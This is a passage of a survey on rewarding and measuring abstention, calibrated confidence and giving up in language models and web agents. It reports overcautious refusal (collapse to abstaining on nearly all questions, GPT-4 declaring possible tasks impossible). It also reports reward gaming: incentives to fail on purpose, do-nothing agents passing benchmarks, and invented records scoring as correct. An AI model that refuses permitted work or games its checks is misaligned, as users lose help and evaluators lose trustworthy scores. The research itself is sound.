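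A developer can also separate the two jobs within one model. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score as a fine-tuning loss to the words that state the confidence. This loss doesn't directly reward the model for changing its answer, so it doesn't create the incentive to fail on purpose. It also doesn't teach the model to answer better.

All of these rewards depend on what counts as correct. If the passages don't contain the answer, a model could write "not enough information" and report 100% confidence, or guess and report nearly 0%. Either confidence could be accurate, depending on the answer key. Tan and colleagues leave the choice of answer key to future work.

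### Rewarding the ranking

Software that applies a threshold to stated confidence needs reports that separate right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is right half the time and reports 75% confidence for every correct answer and 25% for every wrong one. Its calibration error is 0.25, although a threshold of 50% would separate the answers perfectly.

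The Brier score rewards separation as well as calibration, so the same objection doesn't fully apply to it. In the running example, reporting 57% for every question loses 0.245 points per question, while reporting each group's true probability loses 0.156. Still, if the aim is selection, rewarding the ranking directly is a natural idea.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* bases a reward on AURC, the average selective risk over all coverages. Its method, RLSR, pools 32 responses to each of 48 questions and ranks all 1,536 by stated confidence. Each response's weight rises with its rank, from 0.0007 for the least confident to about 0.69 in the middle and 7.9 for the most confident. This weight is added to the reward if the answer is correct and subtracted if it is wrong. Ordinary AURC only penalizes errors, so it would reward a correct answer equally whether the model was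 confident or guessing.

A model can never increase this reward by deliberately answering wrong, because a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one at the same rank. But at the bottom of the ranking the difference is only 0.0013 points, so the reward gives the model little incentive to work on the questions it ranks last.

The reward also doesn't encourage honest probabilities. A response with weight a and probability q of being correct receives an average reward of a × (2q − 1). If q is above 1/2, a higher rank always increases this average, whether q is 0.6 or 0.95. Sorting the responses by q would maximize the pool's total reward, but each response is rewarded for its own rank and not penalized for lowering the ranks of others. Many answers could therefore end up tied at the top.

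RLSR nevertheless improved selection in the paper's experiments. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the modified HotpotQA and tested on both that set and the original.

| Training reward | AURC | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

RLSR also had the best AURC with a Llama model and after training on maths, though its lead on maths was smaller (0.24, against 0.26 for RLCR). To compare confidence without differences in accuracy, the researchers looked at questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. RLSR's average stated confidence was 0.89 when the models were right and 0.52 when they were wrong, while RLCR's averages were 0.45 and 0.39. RLSR's wider gap doesn't prove that its ranking is better, since stretching the confidence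 scale would also widen the gap, but stretching can't explain its lower AURC.

A test on medical exam questions shows how far this is from practical use. The models got 57–59% of the questions right, and the researchers used one set of questions to choose thresholds meant to give 75% accuracy on another. RLSR answered only 3.0% of the test questions, with 78.9% accuracy, and RLCR answered only 1.4%, with 72.2% accuracy. Out of 1,273 questions, that is about 30 correct answers out of 38 for RLSR and 13 out of 18 for RLCR. One more correct answer would have put RLCR above the target, so the test is weak evidence of which method controls errors better.

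### Rewarding coverage at a chosen risk

A user with a fixed error limit cares about one part of the risk-coverage curve. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore reward a model for the share of questions it can answer within such a limit. Their method, CARE, pools 384 responses to 12 questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of seven error limits from 0% to 25%, it finds the confidence threshold that allows the most answers without exceeding the limit.

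Each response then gains or loses points equal to the squared difference between its stated confidence and the threshold. A correct answer gains points when its confidence is above the threshold and loses them when it is below, and the reverse is true for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.5, a correct answer gains 0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and loses 0.04 at 0.3, while a wrong answer gains 0.04 at 0.3.

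CARE also rewards the model for varying the confidence values it reports. Models tend to state round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.9, which leaves software with few thresholds to choose from. One model trained on correctness alone used only four values on a set of maths problems. Even at the best threshold, 33.8% of the released answers were wrong, so the model's coverage was zero at every error limit up to 30%.

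The table shows average coverage on three sets of maths problems. The separate judge is a second model that predicts whether a correctness-only model's answers are right.

| Error limit | RLCR | Separate judge | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 33.6% | 42.4% |
| 10% | 32.9% | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| 20% | 57.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| 30% | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.4% |

RLCR and CARE had the same accuracy, 73.1%, so the gain came from better confidence reports. The headline comparison at the 5% limit exaggerates this gain, because RLCR's coarse reports leave it just above some limits and well within others. By the 30% limit, the two methods are level. The separate judge was about level with CARE at the 10%, 20% and 30% limits, but at 15% it covered 59.2% of questions and CARE covered 66.8%. The judge also transferred poorly to questions outside mathematics, covering 1.5% of them at the 5% limit, compared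 with 15.9% for CARE. When training used HotpotQA instead, CARE covered 23.6% of questions from other sets at that limit and RLCR covered 12.3%.

These figures use thresholds set on the test data, which probably helps CARE more than RLCR because CARE reports more distinct confidence values, giving more thresholds to search. The gains were also less consistent on Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller Google model. After maths training, CARE covered 0.7% of maths problems at a 5% limit and 37.7% at 10%, while RLCR covered none at either. After HotpotQA training, CARE's coverage on other datasets at the 5% limit was 5.0%, below RLCR's 7.8%.

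With rewards like RLCR, a model that can't tell which of its answers will be right does best by reporting their true success rate, because the pushes towards 1 and 0 balance there. This conflicts with Rodriguez and Rohrbach's argument that such rewards push reports towards 0 and 1 and so lose the information needed for ranking. The coverage reward has more of this problem, because a correct answer above the threshold earns as much as a wrong one loses. Moving an answer with a 60% chance of being correct above the threshold therefore raises the expected reward, even if the threshold is for a 5% error limit.

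The rewards for variety probably counteract this by keeping reports from clustering at the ends of the scale. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed the reward for spreading reports across the scale, coverage of the maths problems at the 5% limit fell from 42.4% to 20.1%. Removing the reward for unique values reduced it to 30.2%. With both variety rewards but no coverage reward, coverage was 16.3%, so a good part of the improvement over RLCR came from finer reports alone. Removing the Brier term made little difference.

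The size of the pool mattered just as much. Pooling only the 32 responses to a single question gave no coverage at 5%, and neither did keeping 5,000 or 10,000 responses from earlier in training, when the model's abilities were different.

### Whether CARE pays for failure

The coverage term rewards wrong answers given with confidence below the threshold, so on its own it would encourage a model to fail deliberately. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer reported at 0% confidence earns 0.81 points, while a correct answer reported at 100% earns only 0.01.

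In the full reward, correctness has a weight of 0.5, the Brier term has a weight of 0.1, and the coverage terms have a combined weight of 0.1. The incentive to fail deliberately is strongest when the reported confidence is 0%. At that report, changing a wrong answer into a correct one gains 0.5 points for correctness but loses 0.1 on the Brier term and at most 0.2 on coverage. The net gain is at least 0.2, so deliberate failure lowers the reward if the thresholds stay fixed.

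The margin isn't large. If a developer more than doubled the weight on coverage, failing could increase the model's reward on questions it almost never gets right, at least when the thresholds are close to 1. This agrees with Rodriguez and Rohrbach's warning that careless increases can teach a model to give "terrible answers with confidence 0". A developer who changes the weights should watch accuracy at full coverage, because coverage at a strict limit could stay high even if the model answers everything below it badly.

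### What the reports mean after ranking rewards

Neither RLSR nor CARE rewards a model for matching its stated confidence to its accuracy, so answers given with "90%" confidence may not be right 90% of the time. Software can still use the stated confidence if someone sets the threshold on labelled data, but a person who reads it as a probability could be badly misled.

Rescaling can help. Rodriguez and Rohrbach, for example, fit a curve that converts CARE's confidence reports into probabilities. But fitting the curve requires labelled answers, and a curve fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. Rescaling also doesn't improve how the reports rank answers. In the medical exam test, it compressed the correctness-only model's reports into a narrow range and left the model's risk-coverage curve unchanged.

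It is also uncertain how reliably these rewards improve the ranking. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested RLSR's reward in their own set-up, it did worse than RLCR, with an AURC of 0.217 against 0.193 on maths problems. They updated all of the model's weights, while the original experiments trained only a small set of added weights, which may explain the worse result. The reward also seems to encourage many ties, which could have contributed.

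The confidence stated by a model trained with RLCR has a clearer meaning, but mainly on the kind of question used in training. After training on HotpotQA, the model's calibration error averaged 0.21 on six other question sets, seven times its error on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also found that when the model gave different answers to the same question, its stated confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

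## Agents that can give up, ask or decline

The models in the last two sections answer each question once. An agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching, opening web pages or changing records, and after each step it can carry on, give up or ask for help. A metric that credits abstention therefore affects both which answers an agent gives and how long it keeps trying.

### What changes when a task takes many steps

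Giving up is usually the easiest thing an agent can do. It takes one short reply, whereas a correct answer may require ten successful steps in a row. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the agent completes about 60% of such tasks. At 70% per step, it completes about 3%. An untrained agent therefore earns almost nothing by trying, so even a small reward for giving up is larger than what it can expect from an attempt.

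The chance of success also changes as the agent works. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.4, and each search deducts 0.05. An agent has a 30% chance of being right if it answers now. One more search has a 25% chance of finding a document that would raise that chance to 90%. If the search fails, the chance drops to 10%.

| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.30 |
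| Quit now | 0.40 |
| Search once, then answer whatever happens | 0.25 |
| Search once, then quit if the search fails | 0.475 |

The search is worthwhile only because the agent can still quit afterwards. A successful search scores 0.5 points more than quitting, so if searching deducts 0.05 points, it needs at least a 10% chance of success. If the first search fails and a second has only an 8% chance, the agent should stop. If the abstention reward were 0.8, a successful search would gain only 0.1 points over quitting, and the agent should give up without searching.

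Stopping partway is worse when the agent has already changed something. An agent that cancels a customer's flight and then gives up before booking a new one does more harm than one that declines at the start. Unfinished work is common. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on websites, coding agents failed in 633 of 1,500 runs, and 375 of those failures earned partial credit. Some agents prepared records without saving them, or created files without putting them where the task required. Partial credit helps developers see progress, but a user may have to clean up the unfinished work.

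### A reward that depends on the question

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent had up to 20 turns with the search tool and could reply "not enough information" instead of answering. The test questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three sets of multi-hop questions, which require facts from several articles. For one question, the agent has to find out where a certain German mechanic was born before it can look up what happened to the Curonians, a Baltic people, in that area.

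The effect of a fixed abstention reward depended on the starting model. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen without first showing it examples of successful searches, an abstention reward of 0.05 led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions and get none right. Without the reward, it got 49.3% right. Under Chow's rule, a reward of 0.05 should make an agent abstain only when it is less than 5% sure of its answer.

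This is the collapse described in the section on rewarding "I don't know", and normalization may explain why such a small reward was enough to cause it. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains 15 wrong answers and one abstention. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention a normalized reward of √15, or about 3.9, whether its original reward was 0.05 or 0.9. A single correct answer among 15 wrong ones would get the same normalized reward. An untrained agent produces many groups with no correct answer, and in those groups training reinforces abstaining as strongly as it would reinforce a correct answer.

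Fixed rewards didn't cause a collapse when the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. They did reduce the number of correct answers, so the researchers designed abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), which gives each question its own abstention reward. They first estimate p, the success rate on that question of a model trained without abstention, and raise any estimate below 0.05 to 0.05. The base reward for abstaining is then

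1 − p^γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. Lower values encourage the agent to keep trying.

| Estimated success rate | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Zhang and colleagues justify the formula by treating p^γ as the expected reward for an attempt. But an attempt earns 1 with probability p, so its expected reward is p. The break-even point, where p equals 1 − p^γ, is therefore a success rate of 50% for γ = 1, 38% for γ = 0.5 and about 24.5% for γ = 0.2.

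AWA-RL also adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The expected abstention rate is the average of 1 − p^γ over a batch of questions. The reward falls towards −1 if the agent abstains more often than this and rises towards 1 if it abstains less often. Suppose the expected rate is 30% and the base reward is 0.3. If the agent abstains 65% of the time, the reward drops to −0.35, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. If it abstains 15% of the time, the reward rises to 0.65. In practice, AWA-RL smooths these changes over several steps. An agent that abstained on everything would soon lose points for it, which is probably why AWA-RL didn't collapse even without the initial fine-tuning. Trained without that fine-tuning and with γ = 0.2, the agent got 45.9% of questions right and abstained on 24.6%.

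The next table shows the results with the initial fine-tuning, averaged over the three question sets. The shares of wrong answers and the net scores were calculated from the published figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | Net score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 11.6 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% | 21.5 |
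| Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75.0% | 29.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 25.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 29.9 |

With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL avoided about 16 errors per 100 questions but lost about 2 correct answers. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to nearly the same number of errors but 4 fewer correct answers. The advantage mostly disappeared among the more cautious agents. Compared with a fixed reward of 0.6, AWA-RL with γ = 1 gave 2 more correct answers and 2 more wrong ones, so a user who minds errors more than missing answers should prefer the fixed reward.

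Zhang and colleagues recommend γ = 0.2 because it has the highest F-score, a measure that favors answering. With an error penalty of 1, γ = 1 is better, but only for the fine-tuned model. Without the initial fine-tuning, the agent trained with γ = 1 gave fewer correct answers than the one trained with γ = 0.5 (32.2% against 38.1%) and made more errors (about 32% against 22%). Perhaps the large reward for giving up left it with too little practice at searching.

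Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had a less predictable effect. When they made up 30% of the data, the agent without the initial fine-tuning abstained on 52% of the test questions, while the fine-tuned agent abstained on fewer than 2%.

### What AWA-RL takes from its estimates

Because the reward for abstaining depends on a question's difficulty, an equally confident agent should answer some questions and abstain on others, even when a wrong answer could do the same harm. With γ = 0.2 and no adjustment for the batch, an agent that is 30% sure of its answer after searching should answer if the question's estimated success rate was 80%, since abstaining earns only 0.04. It should abstain if the estimate was 5%, since abstaining then earns 0.45. This makes the reward easier to defend as a training aid than as a description of what users want.

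Bad estimates matter less when γ is low. With γ = 0.2, the base reward never exceeds 0.45, so a question is worth answering if the agent is at least 45% sure, even when the estimate for that question is far too low. With γ = 1, the same mistake could require 95% confidence. Estimates also go out of date as the agent improves. If the agent learns to answer questions that the earlier model failed, its abstention rate falls below the expected rate, and the adjustment then raises the reward for abstaining.

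Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could lead agents to refuse more questions about minority cultures and other subjects that models know poorly. The method also requires running a model over the whole training set to obtain the estimates. All the main results come from one 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of task, so the best setting could easily be different for other models or tasks.

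### Quitting in mid-reasoning

AWA-RL teaches an agent when to give up by changing its weights. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and use a separate program to stop the model. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for models that write long chains of reasoning. After each token, a small unit of text, the program estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and it stops the model if the estimate falls below the abstention reward. That reward can represent the value of passing the question to a person or a stronger model.

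The estimates come from a small neural network trained on the model's internal state during completed attempts. Every point in an attempt gets the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. A model may write a wrong intermediate result and correct it later, so labelling each intermediate result separately could be misleading.

They tested the rule on two models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When the program stopped 90% of Phi-3's attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided before the model started or at a fixed point soon after. For Qwen2.5, which normally got 43% right, the figures were 91% and 75%. Waiting for evidence uses some computation, so at a 10% abstention rate the program saved only 63–86% as many tokens as a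 similar network that judged from the question alone.

A higher abstention reward makes the program stop more attempts, which saves more computation. In these experiments, the remaining answers were also generally more accurate, although the paper's introduction associates higher accuracy with a lower reward.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, the rule never scores worse than letting the model finish or applying the same threshold to the question alone. It can still stop an agent too early. In the worked example, an agent that always answers after searching has a 30% chance of success. That is below the abstention reward of 0.4, so the rule would stop the agent immediately, for a score of 0.40. Searching once and then deciding whether to answer scores 0.475. The rule misses this higher score because it compares quitting now only with continuing to the end, not with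 continuing for a while and quitting later. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this "option value of waiting" when they compare the rule with one that decides at a fixed later point.

The fixed abstention reward is another limitation, especially for agents whose actions change things. Quitting before cancelling a flight may be worth 0.4, while quitting between the cancellation and the new booking may be worth less than a wrong answer. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting the reward depend on how far the model has got in the task, but they haven't tested this.

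### Tasks that are impossible

Some agent benchmarks include impossible tasks, for which declining is the correct response. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks set on working copies of shopping, forum and software-development sites. In one task, the agent has to find a shop's phone number, which the site doesn't give. The expected answer to an impossible task is "N/A" or an equivalent.

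WebArena tested the effect of telling agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. The published percentages imply that 36 of the 812 tasks were impossible. They also imply the following counts for agents that reasoned step by step.

| Model | Told to stop if impossible | Possible tasks completed (of 776) | Impossible tasks recognized (of 36) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 67 | 28 | 11.7% |
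| GPT-4 | No | 101 | 16 | 14.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 50 | 21 | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 47 | 3 | 6.2% |

With the hint, GPT-4 recognized 12 more impossible tasks but completed 34 fewer possible ones. It wrongly declared 54.9% of the possible tasks impossible, which amounts to about 426 mistaken refusals, against 28 correct ones. GPT-3.5 got 21 more tasks right with the hint, but 18 of those were impossible tasks. An agent that always replied "N/A" would have scored 4.4%, not far below GPT-3.5 without the hint.

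Whether the hint improves GPT-4's overall score also depends on the share of tasks that are impossible. The hint would have raised the score if more than about 12% of WebArena's tasks had been impossible, rather than 4.4%, assuming that GPT-4's success rates on possible and impossible tasks don't depend on that share.

These models are now very old. The best agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) completed 73.9% of the tasks in a corrected version of WebArena.

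Some newer agents still stop too soon, and making them continue doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a web agent that learned from short exercises and then ended whole tasks too soon, after a median of 8 steps on a smaller version of WebArena. When the researchers removed the final "done" step from its training, it used all 40 permitted actions in 96% of its attempts, but its success rate only rose from 20.3% to 22.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent couldn't combine short actions into a longer task, even with more steps. A strict step limit has drawbacks too, since the best NorthCUA agent completed 24 tasks that took it at least 50 decisions.

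### Scoring by doing nothing

A benchmark that gives credit for declining also needs to check that the agent had a reason to decline. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten benchmarks and found two that lacked this check.

In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things that break the company's rules, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent passes these tasks if the company's database is unchanged at the end. An agent that does nothing would therefore pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, while an agent running GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. WebArena had a similar fault, because the language model that graded its impossible tasks accepted an empty reply as "N/A".

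A baseline of 38% makes other scores hard to interpret. An agent that scores 60% on the airline tasks might have handled every impossible request properly and completed about 35% of the rest, or it might have completed many more of the possible tasks and broken the rules on several impossible ones. Separate scores for the two groups would distinguish these agents, but they wouldn't show whether an agent that left the database unchanged had understood the rules or just failed to act.

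*WebArena Verified* reports a later audit of all 812 WebArena tasks and repairs to the grading. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, an agent must now return a structured report with a status such as "not found" or "permission denied", and a language model no longer does the grading. So an empty reply fails, and an agent that always reports "not found" can pass only the tasks for which that is the right status. The new version also records the pages an agent requested, which an evaluator could use to check whether it looked before giving up. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in languages with few online resources, still uses the older format and scores impossible tasks by whether the agent returns "N/A".

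The position of τ-bench is less clear. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and offers a version without them. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) released another corrected version, and Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has added fixes from outside users to its own tasks. Better answer keys alone don't stop an idle agent from passing, because the scoring counts an unchanged database as success. Running a do-nothing agent on the corrected airline tasks would show how much of the 38% remains.

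Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found a more extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable source. The original grader checked the format of the results and the agent's log of its work, but not whether the records were right. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

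ComtradeBench also shows that the software around a model can hide the model's decisions about giving up. In the original version, the software retried failed requests automatically, so persistence didn't reflect the model's own decisions. In another version, the model chose whether to retry or skip after a fault, but it never skipped in 120 runs. Because the choice never varied, ComtradeBench couldn't measure how well models made it.

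### Paying for questions

Asking for help differs from giving up because the agent can continue the task afterwards. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book "the usual hotel", and the records show two hotels that the customer has used equally often. The agent has a 50% chance of booking the right one if it guesses and a 95% chance if it asks, but asking interrupts the customer, so it loses 0.1 points. If a correct booking earns 1 point and errors aren't penalized, asking scores 0.85 on average and guessing scores 0.5.

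As with deferral to a helper, an error penalty of λ multiplies the gain from asking by 1 + λ. If the agent were already 90% sure of the hotel, asking would gain 0.05 points with no penalty, which wouldn't be worth it, but a penalty of 3 would raise the gain to 0.2 points and make asking worthwhile.

Few scores work like this. τ-bench grades the final database and certain details in the agent's replies, so an agent could pester the customer about every detail without directly losing points. WebArena's permitted actions don't include asking the user anything, so an agent facing an unclear request has to guess or stop.

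Rewarding an agent for each question it asks creates a different problem. If each question earned 0.1 points, an agent with 20 turns could collect 2 points just by asking questions, twice what it would get for completing the task. Subtracting points for each question is safer, because the agent then gains from asking only when the answer improves its result enough to make up for the penalty.

The best moment to ask is often just before the agent changes something. Cuadron and colleagues compared successful and failed runs on τ-bench. Each additional departure from a successful run in a step that changed the environment was associated with up to 92% lower odds of success on the airline tasks and up to 96% lower odds on the shop tasks. This doesn't show that a question would have prevented the failure. But a customer can say which booking to cancel as easily before the cancellation as after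 it, and the answer can prevent a wrong cancellation only if the agent asks beforehand.

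## Telling warranted abstention from unwarranted

When an agent gives up or a model replies "I don't know", the record doesn't show what it would have answered or whether it would have succeeded. Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions and get 47 right, but the first would have got 10 of its other 40 questions right and the second 36. With an error penalty of 3, answering those questions would have lowered the first system's score by 80 points and raised the second's by 24. Yet both systems get the same coverage, precision, net score and hallucination rate, because each has 47 correct answers, 13 errors and 40 abstentions. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to recover the missing answers or estimate them.

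### Making the system answer

A forced-answer test directly recovers the answers a system withheld. The evaluator runs the system normally, then reruns the cases it declined with an instruction that rules out abstaining. If the share of correct answers is above the abstention threshold, the system would have scored higher by answering all of those cases. In the example, the threshold is 75% and the two systems get 25% and 90% of their declined cases right, so only the second would have scored higher.

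Accuracy below the threshold on the declined questions doesn't show that every abstention was warranted, though. In the running example with a penalty of 1, a system that answers only the 40 questions it is surest about would have gotten about 22 of the other 60 right, or 37%, which is below the 50% threshold. But 20 of those 60 had a 60% chance of a correct answer, which is above the threshold, so the system should have answered them. Splitting the declined questions by confidence, topic or difficulty before comparing their accuracy with the threshold makes such mistakes easier to find.

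The test also needs enough cases. Getting 34 of 40 declined questions right (85%) is only weak evidence that a system's true rate is above a 75% threshold, because a system with a true rate of exactly 75% would do at least that well about one time in ten. With 85 right out of 100, that chance drops to about 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting over-abstention at this threshold, an evaluator needs roughly 40 declined cases if the true rate is 90%, 100 if it is 85% and 440 if it is 80%.

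The clearest result so far comes from Che and colleagues' collapsed model, which got nearly all of its forced answers right. Other results are harder to interpret. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models true/false logic problems, with and without an extra "Unknown" option. Every problem had an answer, but the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Without that option, they got about 66% of the problems they had abstained on right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflected a bias rather than an inability, but a model would also get 66% right if it could solve 32% of the problems and guessed on the rest. Whether the abstentions were mistakes depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering would have earned 0.32 points per problem with a penalty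 of 1, but lost 0.36 with a penalty of 3.

A model's explanation for abstaining cannot replace the test. For 94.6–100% of these abstentions, the three models' explanations cited the problem rather than the model's own ability. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions by models they had trained on logic puzzles. They found similar wording whether the model had avoided an error by abstaining or had abstained on a puzzle that models trained with lower penalties often solved.

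### Whether forcing changes the answer

A system forced to answer may not give the answer it was withholding, because the instruction to answer could make it reason for longer or guess carelessly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, faced this problem with 12 versions of small open models, each tested on 1,000 short factual questions. Moon told each version never to abstain, collected its answers to all the questions, and compared them with the questions it declined under a stated scoring rule.

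To judge the models' choices about when to abstain, Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its forced answer was correct, then calculated the result of declining the same number of questions, choosing those with the lowest ratings. The models had withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than this rule would have. When the ratings came from asking the models beforehand whether they knew the answer, the models' own choices appeared to withhold about 6 fewer correct answers per 100 abstentions than the rule, although that difference could be chance. These comparisons also changed with the choice of grader and the treatment of answers that differed between prompts. So a forced-answer result within a few points of the threshold is weak evidence either way.

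The wording of the instruction matters too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that abstention rose by 41 points for gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, when a user insisted on a claim that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. A confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered abstention by 32 points for Google's Gemma. The user had asked the model to confirm the claim, so some of the extra abstentions may just be replies that it couldn't. A forced-answer instruction should therefore ask for the model's best answer without suggesting one.

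An evaluator can check for such effects by giving the same instruction on cases that the system answered voluntarily. If accuracy on those cases changes, the instruction has affected more than the decision to abstain. The evaluator can also collect the forced answers before allowing abstention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then saw them again with an option to abstain. The second prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

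Moon also used a check that needs no forced answers. If a model's beliefs stay the same and it declines a question at a 50% threshold, it should also decline it at 90%. In the worst case, one version broke this rule on 40% of the questions. A separate experiment added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". At a 75% threshold, this raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models abstained far more often but were no more responsive to the threshold.

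### Estimating the missing answers

A hospital testing a company's diagnostic software may have no way to make it answer when it abstains. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, suggest treating the declined answers as missing data, as statisticians treat unanswered survey questions. They estimate a counterfactual score, which is what a system would get if it couldn't abstain.

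In one of their examples, two systems each face 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. Both answer every easy case correctly and abstain at random 80% of the time on hard cases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases answered | 10 | 10 |
| Correct among those | 8 | 6 |
| Precision over all answers | 97% | 93% |
| Estimated accuracy without abstaining | 90% | 80% |
| Estimated accuracy on declined cases | 80% | 60% |

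Each answered hard case stands for five hard cases, so System A's 8 correct answers count as 40. Adding the 50 easy ones gives 90. The estimate is sensitive to chance, because one more correct answer on a hard case would raise it by 5 points.

At a 75% threshold, A over-abstained on the hard cases and B was right to decline them. Choe and colleagues contrast their counterfactual score with an older one that gives credit for correct answers and for declining cases the system would have got wrong. The older score ranks B above A, 72 to 66, and comes closer to measuring warranted abstention. The counterfactual score suits a hospital that may need the hidden answers when no doctor is free. Neither score accounts for the harm of an error, so an evaluator still has to compare accuracy on the declined cases with a threshold.

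One of the method's two assumptions is that, among identical inputs, the cases a system declines are no harder than the ones it answers. This holds if the system has never seen the test cases, because it then can't use the correct answers to decide whether to respond. But it may not hold among cases that only share a rough label such as "hard". If System A had chosen the 10 easiest of its hard cases to answer, the estimate of 90% would be too high.

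The second assumption, which statisticians call positivity, is that the system has some chance of answering every kind of case. If System A never answered a hard case, its accuracy without abstaining could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and more test data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. This is a serious limitation because an ordinary confidence threshold always declines the same cases. Choe and colleagues got the right result in one comparison of two such classifiers, but they explain that this was because the two happened to decline similar images and perform about equally well on them.

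Real inputs rarely fall into two clear groups, so the researchers' estimator uses two fitted models. One predicts how well the system does on each input, and the other how likely it is to abstain. The estimator starts from the first model's predictions and corrects them using the answers the system gave, with more weight on answers to inputs it usually declines. In simulations with 2,000 cases, its 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between two systems about 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on predicted performance alone missed it at least 64% of the time.

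Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to reveal a small random share of the answers their systems withhold. If a system declined 4,000 cases and the company revealed 5% of the answers, an evaluator would have 200 to grade. If 85% of those were correct, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The selection has to be random because a company that chose which answers to reveal could make its system's abstentions look justified.

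### Who gets an answer

Abstention can improve a system's average accuracy and still make things worse for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. In each, a misleading feature usually goes with the correct label. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed or treated yet.

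The researchers divided each dataset into groups by label and misleading feature, trained an ordinary classifier, and raised its confidence threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, where the classifier judges how two sentences relate, cutting coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. Results on the other three datasets were mixed.

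This happened because the worst groups had a large share of confident errors, so a higher threshold could remove unsure correct answers and leave the confident wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Training the classifier to do well on whichever group had the highest loss largely solved the problem, but that method needs group labels for the training data.

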